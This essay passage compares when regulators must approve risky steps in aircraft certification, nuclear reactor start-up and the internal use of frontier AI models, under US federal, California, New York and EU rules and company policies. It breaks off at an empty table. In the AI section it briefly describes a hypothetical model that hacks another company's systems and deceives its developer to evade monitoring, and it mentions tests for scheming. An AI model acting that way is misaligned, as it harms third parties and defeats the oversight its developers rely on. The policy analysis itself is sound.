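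Delegation exists partly because the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check everything, and partly because the company's own specialists know the aircraft best. The main objection is that these specialists are judging their employer's product. This objection became a national issue after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee reported several cases in which Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. These failures occurred during approval of the design, long after the first flight, but the same kind of unit can also handle the experimental certificate needed before that flight.

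Congress kept delegation but tightened it. A law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each member of the company units that work on type certification, and makes it an offence for company supervisors to interfere with them. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors, which lets the agency compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

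### From first flight to type certificate

An experimental certificate lets a company collect evidence. To put the aircraft into airline service it generally needs a type certificate for the design and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, as the law firm Holland &amp; Knight (2026) explains in an article that calls certification perhaps the most time-consuming and detailed part of getting a new design into operation. In outline, the process goes like this:

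1. The company applies, and settles with the FAA which rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of the application. If a feature is so new that no rule covers it, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft.
2. The two sides agree on how the company will show that it meets each rule, whether by analysis, ground test, inspection or flight.
3. The company flies its own tests under the experimental certificate and reports the results to the FAA.
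4. Once the FAA is satisfied with the reports, and with evidence that the test aircraft matches the design, its pilots take part in official tests.
5. Most aircraft must also fly for at least 150 hours to show that they work reliably, or 300 hours if they have a new type of turbine engine.
6. The FAA issues the type certificate.

After that, individual aircraft need far less scrutiny. If a factory holds a production certificate, which the FAA grants after examining its quality system, a new aircraft is entitled to a standard airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect it. Each new aircraft still has its own first flight, and the FAA can issue a special flight permit for testing new production aircraft.

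The Cessna SkyCourier, a twin-engined cargo and commuter aircraft, went through the process quite quickly. Textron Aviation announced it in November 2017, with FedEx as the first customer. By March 2020 engineers had ground-tested the prototype's engines, fuel system, propeller controls and connections to the cockpit electronics. The prototype first flew on 17 May 2020, for a little over two hours. Textron then added more test aircraft, and the test fleet flew about 2,100 hours. The FAA issued the type certificate on 11 March 2022, almost 22 months after the first flight, and FedEx received its first aircraft that May.

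The SkyCourier is a simple aircraft, with fixed landing gear and an unpressurized cabin. A large business jet takes longer to certify. The Gulfstream G700 first flew on 14 February 2020, three months before the SkyCourier, and received its type certificate on 29 March 2024.

Later changes to the design also need approval. A minor change, which has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, can receive simplified approval, while a major one requires the company to show again that the affected parts meet the rules. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to examine nearly the whole aircraft, the company must apply for a new type certificate. A design can still change a great deal without needing one, as with the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved as an amendment to a type certificate from the 1960s.

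Rules written for familiar aircraft can slow down unfamiliar ones. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* reports that on 26 June 2026 the FAA proposed updating its standards for large aircraft to turn exemptions and special conditions it often grants into ordinary rules. Holland & Knight describes a bill in Congress meant to improve type certification, including for new classes of aircraft that have no standards yet, such as electric air taxis. Neither proposal would remove the need for a certificate before the first flight.

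### The G650 crash at Roswell

On 2 April 2011 an experimental Gulfstream G650, a business jet then in development, crashed at the airport in Roswell, New Mexico, while its crew were collecting takeoff data for the type certificate. Two pilots and two flight test engineers, all Gulfstream employees, died.

The test simulated an engine failure during takeoff. The pilots reduced the right engine to idle and continued the takeoff on the left one. They were trying to reach V2, the speed that a large aircraft must have by the time it is 35 feet above the runway with one engine out. A lower V2 lets the aircraft use a shorter runway, which customers like. As the G650 lifted off, the airflow over its right wing broke away and the wing stalled, losing lift. The aircraft rolled to the right and its wingtip struck the runway. The aircraft then slid off the runway, hit a concrete structure and caught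 fire.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Close to the ground it stalls at a smaller angle than it does higher up, and Gulfstream had to estimate how much smaller. It underestimated the difference, so the wing stalled sooner than expected. Gulfstream had also used the estimate to set the cockpit stall warning, so the pilots got no warning until after the stall had begun.

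The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates air accidents, found that Gulfstream already had evidence of the error. A G650 had rolled without any command from the pilots during a takeoff test in November 2010, and again on 14 March 2011, 19 days before the crash. The pilots recovered both times. A stall of the right outer wing caused both rolls, but Gulfstream did not work that out until after the accident. The NTSB concluded that a thorough analysis of either event could have shown the company that its estimate was too high.

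Gulfstream had also set the target V2 speeds too low and had not checked them properly before using them. Test crews kept overshooting the target, which could have alerted the company to the error. Instead, according to the NTSB, the team made "persistent and increasingly aggressive attempts" to achieve it. The NTSB also criticised the programme's management, citing an aggressive schedule, unclear responsibilities and poor control of known risks. Gulfstream was aiming for certification in the third quarter of that year.

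The FAA's limits partly worked. Gulfstream had taken a risky test to a quiet airport, only people needed for the test were on board, and nobody on the ground was hurt. But the certificate could not ensure that Gulfstream understood its own test results, because the application does not cover the choice of test speeds, the stall estimate, or what the company must do when a test goes wrong in a way it cannot explain. Drug sponsors must tell the FDA about an unexpected, life-threatening reaction within seven days. Neither section 21.193 nor the general limits on experimental flying contains a similar rule. If the FAA had required a report on the roll of November 2010, one of its engineers might have asked whether the wing had stalled, or might have accepted the company's explanation.

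Unlike TeGenero before the TGN1412 trial, Gulfstream had two warnings from its own tests. The crew at Roswell was already about as small as the test allowed, but someone with the authority to stop the tests until the company had explained the rolls might have saved them.

Gulfstream suspended G650 flights for about eight weeks, then resumed testing and corrected the takeoff speeds. The FAA granted a provisional type certificate in November 2011 and a full one on 7 September 2012. The NTSB asked the FAA to warn other manufacturers that wings near the ground can stall earlier than predicted. It also asked the FAA to help a committee of flight test specialists write safety guidance for company test programmes, and then to encourage manufacturers to follow it. The FAA already had a procedure for managing risk in tests that involved its own staff, but it did not bind a company flying its own tests.

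## Nuclear reactors: permission before fuel is loaded

The NRC, which licenses civilian reactors, gets involved much earlier than the FAA does because starting a reactor is hard to undo. A company needs the NRC's permission to build a power reactor, to keep nuclear fuel on the site and to load it into the reactor. Once a reactor has sustained a chain reaction for any length of time, its fuel and the steel around it are radioactive, and some of that radioactivity lasts for decades. After the Roswell crash, by contrast, Gulfstream grounded its G650s, corrected the takeoff speeds and went back to flying the same design.

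A chain reaction starts when a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, while the rest escape or are absorbed by other materials. Engineers track the balance with a number called k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is 0.95, a thousand neutrons fall to about 600 after ten generations, and the reaction dies out. At k = 1 the number of neutrons stays constant and the reactor is critical, the normal state of a running reactor. Above 1, the power rises. Operators adjust k mainly with control rods, which absorb neutrons.

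### From construction permit to commercial operation

The older licensing process has two steps. The NRC grants a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then an operating licence once the company has submitted a final safety analysis and substantially completed the plant. Every American power reactor now running was licensed this way except Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia.

Its weakness is that the regulator makes the main safety decision after the company has spent most of the money. In 1961 labour unions took this objection to the Supreme Court in a case about Fermi 1, a reactor under construction near Detroit. The Court let the government postpone its final safety finding until the operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would favour the company over the public. (Fermi 1 opened, and part of its core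 melted in 1966, without harming anyone outside the plant.)

In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, which authorises both construction and operation. The NRC settles the design questions before construction starts. The company must then prove that it built what the licence describes by completing a list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with its own criterion for passing. One item might require a pressure test on a set of pipes and a report showing that the result meets the engineering code. Vogtle Unit 3, which received its combined licence in February 2012, had 398 of these items.

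Holding nuclear fuel requires a separate licence, which at Vogtle was included in the combined licence. Southern Nuclear, the company that operates the plant, could "receive and possess, but not use" the fuel until the NRC had found that the reactor met all its criteria. The company received the first fuel in December 2020, almost two years before loading it into the reactor.

NRC rules require a power plant's full security programme, including guards and background checks on people with access, to be in place before fuel enters the plant's protected area. Southern Nuclear asked for more time because the full programme would have hampered its construction workers. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (2021) granted an exemption that let the company wait until just before it loaded fuel into each reactor. Until then the fuel stayed in a controlled area under a lighter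 security plan. The NRC reasoned that fresh fuel of this kind poses no significant risk to the public and that the security risk rises only after the fuel has been in a running reactor.

Next, the NRC must find that the plant meets the criteria in its licence. The company must tell the NRC its planned fuel-loading date at least 270 days ahead and update the schedule every 30 days. At least 180 days ahead, the NRC must publish a notice, and the public then has 60 days to request a hearing on whether the plant meets the criteria. Southern Nuclear reported on 29 July 2022 that it had completed all 398 items, and the NRC made its finding on 3 August. It could decide in five days because it had inspected the work and reviewed the company's notices during construction. Those reviews and inspections were the main basis for the decision, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit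 3; Operation Under a Combined License* (2022). Unlike a drug trial, which can start by default, a reactor cannot be loaded with fuel until the NRC makes this finding.

| Date | Vogtle Unit 3 |
|---|---|
| February 2012 | NRC issues the combined licence |
| December 2020 | First fuel arrives on site |
| 29 July 2022 | Company reports all 398 items complete |
| 3 August 2022 | NRC finds that the plant meets its criteria |
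| Mid-October 2022 | Company loads the fuel |
| 6 March 2023 | First criticality |
| 1 April 2023 | First electricity to the grid |
| 29 May 2023 | Full power |
| 31 July 2023 | Commercial operation |

Workers lowered 157 fuel assemblies into the reactor over a few days. First criticality came nearly five months later, after the company had tested the fuelled plant without a chain reaction and dealt with a vibrating pipe in a cooling system. To reach criticality, operators withdrew control rods and diluted the cooling water's boron, which also absorbs neutrons. They watched the neutron count as k approached 1.

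Low-power tests come next, typically below 5 per cent of full power. *Summary of Factory Fueling and Testing Risks* (Vaddi and Huning, 2025), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists the aims of the whole start-up programme, which include checking the computer models that predict how the plant would behave in an accident, familiarising the operators with the plant and trying out the emergency procedures. Little radioactive material builds up during the low-power tests, so the main safety task, at least in a very small reactor, is controlling the chain reaction. At higher power the plant must also remove a great deal of heat, even after shutdown, because the radioactive products of fission keep releasing it.

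The company then raised the power in steps. Under the licence, it reviews the results of each stage itself and notifies the NRC before moving to the next, while NRC inspectors based at the plant watch the work. The owner decides when to declare commercial operation. A faulty generator seal delayed that declaration by some weeks in the summer of 2023. By then, almost a year had passed since the NRC gave permission to load the fuel.

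### Why operation begins with fuel loading

The NRC has historically treated a reactor as "in operation" from the moment fuel loading begins, and the company needs an operating licence or the finding under a combined licence before loading starts. The rule applies even though fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, workers can handle it without heavy shielding, and a reactor full of it produces no power while its control rods are in place.

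The reasons go back to the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1960 a commenter on a proposed rule suggested allowing fuel loading and initial tests under a construction permit. The Commission's staff objected that these steps introduce a nuclear risk. Six months later an accident in Idaho showed how quickly that risk can cause harm. Three men were working on a small Army reactor, shut down for maintenance, when one of them lifted the central control rod too far. The reactor went critical in a fraction of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three.

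Fuel loading matters because no action in the control room can start a chain reaction until the fuel is in the reactor, after which a single mistake might. It is also a convenient trigger point because it is visible, takes days and is scheduled months in advance.

In 1970 the Commission proposed letting companies load fuel under a construction permit, provided the reactor did not go critical, and called the hazards of loading fresh fuel "minimal". It dropped the idea in 1971 because the change would save little time and might complicate licensing. The choice of fuel loading as the trigger has thus rested partly on safety and partly on administrative convenience. The NRC staff paper *Micro-Reactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations* (2024) recounts this history and notes that the Atomic Energy Act does not prevent the NRC from choosing a different milestone.

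### Reactors that leave the factory with fuel inside

That staff paper was about microreactors, which produce roughly 1 per cent or less of the power of a large plant. Several companies want to build them in factories, load them with fuel and perhaps test them there, and then ship them to customers. Under the historical definition, a fuelled microreactor would be "in operation" even while being shipped by truck. The NRC's rules for operating reactors assume a fixed site with licensed operators and working safety systems, and they don't provide for transporting an operating reactor.

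The staff proposed to treat a fuelled microreactor as not in operation if it had "features to preclude criticality". These must make a chain reaction impossible under any conditions, including when several parts fail from the same cause. Examples are bolts, locks or welds that hold the control rods in place, disconnected rod drives, and extra neutron absorbers fixed in the core. Removing the features must take significant and deliberate work. The staff argued that with these features the fuel is no more hazardous inside the reactor than in a licensed storage container. Operation would begin when someone removes the features, because that step makes a chain reaction possible, as loading fuel does in an ordinary reactor.

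The Commission agreed on 17 June 2025 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). It also approved fuel loading at a factory under a licence to possess nuclear fuel, and allowed the staff to apply the rules for non-power reactors, such as research reactors, to tests there. In *Commissioner Marzano's Comments on SECY-24-0008* (2025), which explains the commissioner's vote, Marzano favoured tying operation to a reactor's physical ability to sustain a chain reaction. On this view, a manufacturer that has tested a microreactor can refit the features that block criticality, and the reactor is then no longer in operation. The Commission asked its staff to make clear that the licence does not authorise running at power while the features are in place. An AI model that has no tools or network access may seem comparable to a reactor whose criticality is blocked.

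Moving the trigger point also affected other rules. Congress had tied the public's right to a hearing to the "initial loading of fuel into a plant" by the holder of a combined licence. If a microreactor arrives with its fuel already inside, the customer never loads any, so a literal reading would have removed the hearing. The staff recommended timing the hearing notice by the removal of the features instead. They also listed many other regulations that use fuel loading as a deadline and would need a substitute or an exemption.

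The NRC was meanwhile writing Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. The version proposed in October 2024 required any reactor fuelled at a factory to have at least two independent physical mechanisms, each able to prevent criticality by itself under "optimum" moderation and reflection, according to the NRC's *Draft Section 53.1480* (2024). Moderation means slowing neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium, and reflection means bouncing escaping neutrons back into the core. Water does both, so the designer would have had to plan for accidents such as the reactor falling from a truck into a river.

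The final rule took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 53.620 Manufacturing* (2026), which covers factory fuelling, no longer mentions two mechanisms or the worst-case assumption. It requires "features to prevent criticality that are specified in" the manufacturing licence, so the number and strength of the features now depend on what the NRC accepts in each case. That gives designers more freedom but makes the protection harder to judge from the rule alone. Separate rules for handling fuel at the factory keep part of the earlier approach. They generally call for designs in which two unlikely and independent things must go wrong before an accidental chain reaction is possible.

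The final text is strict in other respects. It covers only fresh fuel, and only a certified fuel handler may load that fuel or change the features that prevent criticality. No one may remove these features until the owner has installed the reactor at its final site and the NRC has made its finding or issued an operating licence. A reactor has "commenced operation" as soon as anyone starts to remove them.

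### Test reactors and the Energy Department's route

Universities and laboratories run about thirty research reactors under NRC licences. They also need permission to build and operate them, but under the Atomic Energy Act the NRC may regulate the reactors only as much as safety and security require. Vaddi and Huning argue that a factory test bay should have this kind of licence. A microreactor generates less than 50 megawatts of electricity, so a test at 5 per cent power would reach 2.5 megawatts at most and leave very little radioactive material. At Vogtle Unit 3, 5 per cent of the heat output is about 170 megawatts, more than most microreactors would produce at full power.

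The December 2024 draft would have added limits in case the NRC's judgement about risk was wrong. It suggested capping test power at a small fraction of the reactor's rating, such as 5 per cent. It would also have limited the dose to anyone outside the factory to 0.1 rem in the year after an accident, the same as the annual limit for the public from a plant's normal operation. The factory would have had to meet this dose limit without relying on anyone to take the right action.

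Since 2025 developers have also been able to test a reactor without an NRC licence. The Department of Energy has long authorised reactors at its own laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to open that route to private companies and set a goal of three new reactors reaching criticality by 4 July 2026. The Department chose 11 projects that August, and each company pays its own costs. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists five steps a company must complete before the Department authorises start-up: a partnership agreement, an agreement on the safety design, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis and a readiness review.

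Four reactors met the deadline. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 went critical on 4 June, followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250, Deployable Energy's Unity and, early on 4 July, Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X. The Department of Energy (2026) celebrated this as proof that regulatory reform can speed up innovation. However, the order had asked for reactors outside the national laboratories, and at least two of the four ran at Idaho National Laboratory. A fifth reactor, Oklo's Groves-1 in Texas, went critical after the deadline, on 5 August.

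These first tests were at "zero power", in which a reactor sustains a chain reaction but makes almost no heat. They check the core's geometry, the control rods and the physics calculations without a flow of coolant, as New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* explains of the Mark-0. Antares has already taken the Mark-0 apart to make room for a reactor that it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027. The results show that the Department can authorise a zero-power test quickly. Running at power is harder to make safe, and in late November 2026 the Department was only beginning to authorise it by the same route. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported on 12 November that the Department had released Groves-1 from its last hold point, three months after first criticality. Another company, Radiant, had an approved safety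 analysis for full-power operation and was going through its readiness review before loading fuel.

One objection to this route is that the Energy Department both promotes these reactors and decides whether they are safe enough to start, in this case with a deadline from the president. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it combined those two roles, and created the NRC to take over regulating civilian reactors. The NRC still decides whether a design can go into commercial use. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) describes a rule, finalised on 22 October 2026, that lets applicants rely on tests done for the Energy Department or the Department of War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial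 one (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*).

### Which changes need fresh approval

A power plant runs for decades, and its owner constantly replaces parts and rewrites procedures. If every change needed NRC approval, the agency would do little else. Section 50.59 of its regulations lets the owner make a change, or run a test that the plant's safety report does not describe, without asking first. The owner must apply for a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

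- make an accident or equipment failure that the safety report covers more than minimally more likely;
- make the consequences of one more than minimally worse;
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a failure with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the containment;
- depart from a calculation method that the safety report used to set the design requirements.

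The nuclear industry's guidance, which the NRC has endorsed, defines "minimally" numerically for the consequences of an accident. A change may increase the calculated dose by up to a tenth of the gap between that dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 10 rem and the limit is 25, the gap is 15, so a change may add up to 1.5 rem without approval, provided the total stays within any stricter guideline for that accident. The owner must keep a written evaluation of each change and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

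The owner first decides whether a change is large enough to need the NRC's review, and it can get this wrong. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant between 2009 and 2011. It concluded under section 50.59 that the new design did not itself need an amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspections found unusual wear in thousands of others. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison retired both in June 2013. The NRC's inspector general later reported that the agency had missed opportunities to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation. Requiring an amendment might not have saved the plant, since NRC reviewers would have had to find an error in the computer modelling that the designers had missed.

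### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company passed the first trigger point for its Shoreham plant on Long Island but never got past the last one. It began building the plant in the 1970s, about 60 miles from Manhattan. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required plans for protecting people within about ten miles of a plant before it would license full-power operation. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in a plan. New York State supported the county.

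A 1982 NRC rule let the agency license fuel loading and tests at up to 5 per cent of full power without reviewing the local emergency plans, because a reactor that has run only at low power contains too little radioactive material to threaten a wide area. The NRC licensed fuel loading at Shoreham in December 1984, and the reactor first went critical in February 1985. That July, the NRC authorised operation at up to 5 per cent. New York and Suffolk County asked a federal appeals court to stop the tests, arguing that they would contaminate a plant that might never open, but the court refused.

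The company ran the reactor on and off until 1987, producing about as much energy as it would have in two days at full power. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar and never run it commercially. The NRC granted a full-power licence that April, but the company did not use it.

The low-power rule was probably right about the danger to Long Island's residents, but it did not require regulators to consider what the tests would make irreversible if the final permission never came. Before February 1985 the company owned an unused power station and a load of fresh fuel, which it could have dismantled or sold with little difficulty. Afterwards, dismantling the plant required specialists to cut up and remove its contaminated parts. Testing early had advantages, because delay on a plant that cost more than $5 billion was expensive and tests can reveal defects while there is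 time to fix them. But those advantages depended on the plant opening, and the county and the state were already trying to prevent that when the tests began.

The state authority that took over Shoreham spent about $186 million on decommissioning. It also had to pay a Pennsylvania utility to take the slightly used fuel. The NRC ended the licence in 1995, ten years after the first chain reaction.

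## Where AI laws and company policies place the trigger point today

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get a regulator's permission before using a new frontier model internally. Existing rules impose lighter duties, such as filing a form, publishing a report or letting the government test the model, and several different events can trigger them. Which event triggers a duty depends on how each text defines a few ordinary words, chiefly "deploy", "release" and "use".

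### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs several agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".

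While a model is still under development, its developer can ask whether it will be covered. But the access period is measured back from the model's release to outsiders, and the scheme does not mention use by the developer's own staff.

The order also bars agencies from treating it as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, point out that a company faces no penalty for staying out of the scheme, although it might find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as a trusted partner. The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

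The length of the access period determines which stages of a model's life the government can see. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview shows the difference. Anthropic put an early version into internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Counting back from the announcement:

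- 14 days would have started on 24 March, four weeks after internal use began;
- 30 days would have started on 8 March, 12 days after internal use began;
- 90 days would have started on 7 January, almost seven weeks before it.

Only the 90-day version could have let the government see the model before Anthropic's staff were using it widely, and that assumes Anthropic had something worth testing in January and knew its launch date three months ahead.

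Despite the ban on licensing, the government can still stop a model by other means. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic had to suspend access to two of its models because of US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports. But no standing rule specifies in advance which step a developer needs clearance for.

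### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power, but most of its duties begin later.

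The main public duty begins when the company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. The company must publish a transparency report before or when it does so. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview appears to count as deployment, because the partners are third parties who use the model. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model does not count, and neither does use by the company's own staff.

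In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. California's definition closes off that reading. The law deals with internal use separately, through three duties on companies above the revenue threshold:

1. The company must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
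2. The framework must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
3. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

The review before extensive internal use comes closest to a trigger point, but the law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, how deeply the company builds it into its systems or how far it relies on the results. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely while it was still in training. Such a company could date extensive use from the first checkpoint that staff used widely, from the day it connected the model to agentic tools, or from the day the finished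 version replaced the checkpoints.

The law also lets the company decide what the review must show. An FDA reviewer can hold a drug trial because the sponsor has not supplied enough information, but California has no such reviewer. The company writes its own procedure and the state can penalise it for breaking that procedure, so a cautious company takes on a stricter legal duty than a careless one.

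The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This high threshold also limits which incidents developers must report. For example, a model in internal testing might break into another company's computers, injuring nobody but causing a few million dollars of damage. The developer would probably have to report this within 15 days only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

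The public sees little of what the state receives. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) lists a provision on publishing internal-use assessments in an August 2025 version of the bill, but under the enacted law the summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the general approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold most of the expertise, then collects evidence and checks their claims. The checking is the weak part so far. Kwon and Casper object that officials get summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. Singer's group also wants California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

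New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's SB 53. A company's safety framework must cover the same topics in both states, and its transparency report is due at the same point, before or at deployment (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). New York's governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill differs from SB 53 in some details (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York, compared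 with 15 days in California. New York also requires a company to get the state's agreement if it wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries.

Under the New York bill, a large frontier developer also may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. In form this is a true trigger point, and it comes before training starts. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about the model. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the ownership or other details change. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Officials do learn from the statements whom to call, which Kwon and Casper count as an advantage over California, where the state must work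 out for itself which companies the law covers.

New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If a company trained a model elsewhere and ran it only for staff in California, the act would not apply until the model was deployed or operating in New York.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between an AI model and an AI system, which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Most duties begin with "placing on the market", the first supply of a system or model on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it. For systems, "putting into service" can also trigger duties. Article 3(11) defines this to include supply "for own use", so a company that builds an AI system and uses it in its Paris office has put it into service even if no customer uses it.

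This leaves open how the Act treats frontier models. An in-house coding agent will seldom fall into the Act's high-risk categories, such as hiring or critical infrastructure, so the Act attaches few duties to it as a system. The duties concerning large-scale harm apply to general-purpose models, for which Article 2(1)(a) mentions only "placing on the market". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out two ways the Act might still apply to a model that a company keeps in-house.

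One reading relies on Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper find this persuasive because a company can hardly use a model for real work without connecting it to tools and other software, which makes it part of a system. The other reading is that "placing on the market" covers making a model available for any business use in the EU, including the provider's own.

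The same recital supports the opposite view. It applies the duties "once" a model is on the market and leaves out models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping. It also exempts a model used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer whose internal model writes the training code for its next commercial model would have trouble claiming that exemption, since the work feeds directly into a product. Under the recital, models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding as its articles are, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give each sentence.

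Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Read broadly, this could cover most of what happens inside an AI company. Kwon and Casper argue that the exclusion covers only work that comes before any deployment, including internal deployment, so it ends when staff begin relying on the system. This line is hard to apply to a model that runs experiments for its successor, because that model is in operation and in development at once. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems built and used only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that it protects work on commercial models.

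The Act's definition concerns own use in the Union, so a model used only by staff in San Francisco or London would not be in service under the Act.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act can require a provider to notify the European Commission about a model during training or even before it. The notice is due within two weeks of the model meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of the provider learning that it will. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The notice gives the Commission an early warning, but the provider does not have to wait for a reply.

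The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details for its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They promise to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". According to Kwon and Casper, they reassess a model when the computing power used to train or run it crosses set thresholds, or when it gains new tools and access. This suits internal use better than a single check before launch, because giving a model access to the company's servers can matter more than the launch date. But companies set their own risk tiers and judge for themselves whether a change has undermined the earlier safety argument. The detailed model report is due only when the company places the model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's procedures and reports of serious incidents.

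Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single report on internal use that would satisfy California, New York and the EU code. A developer would write one whenever it put a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, rather than quarterly as in California, and would have to argue in it that the use was safe.

### What the companies require of themselves

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review that the company added for the model. The trigger was the model's connection to agentic tools. This is the most specific internal trigger point that any of the three companies has made public.

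OpenAI ties its rules mainly to what a model can do. Its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version), sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "critical" level also needs them during development. The tests cover major agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they represent a large step in capability. The requirement during development is why the company's August statement about GPT-6 Astra mattered. Once OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capability, its policy gave it reason to protect the model during training.

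Google DeepMind's triggers depend on capability and, for internal use, scale. The company already reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, before external launches of models that reached certain capability levels. In September 2025 it extended the practice to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A model with dangerous hacking skills but modest research ability would not trigger that internal review.

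These policies leave a lot of room for differences in practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked companies when outside safety tests took place. The answers in its *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) include tests completed before broad internal deployment, tests completed after it, and a middle case in which only the tests for hacking, scheming and awareness of being tested came first. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised OpenAI's outside testing but urged the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". The institute published this advice before OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer.

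A company can change any of these rules. In California it must publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. It can drop an internal check without telling the public if it never wrote that check into the framework.

### The rules by stage

The table follows a model from training to general release. "State laws" means SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose duties start in 2027.

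| Stage | Federal order | State laws | EU Act and code | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
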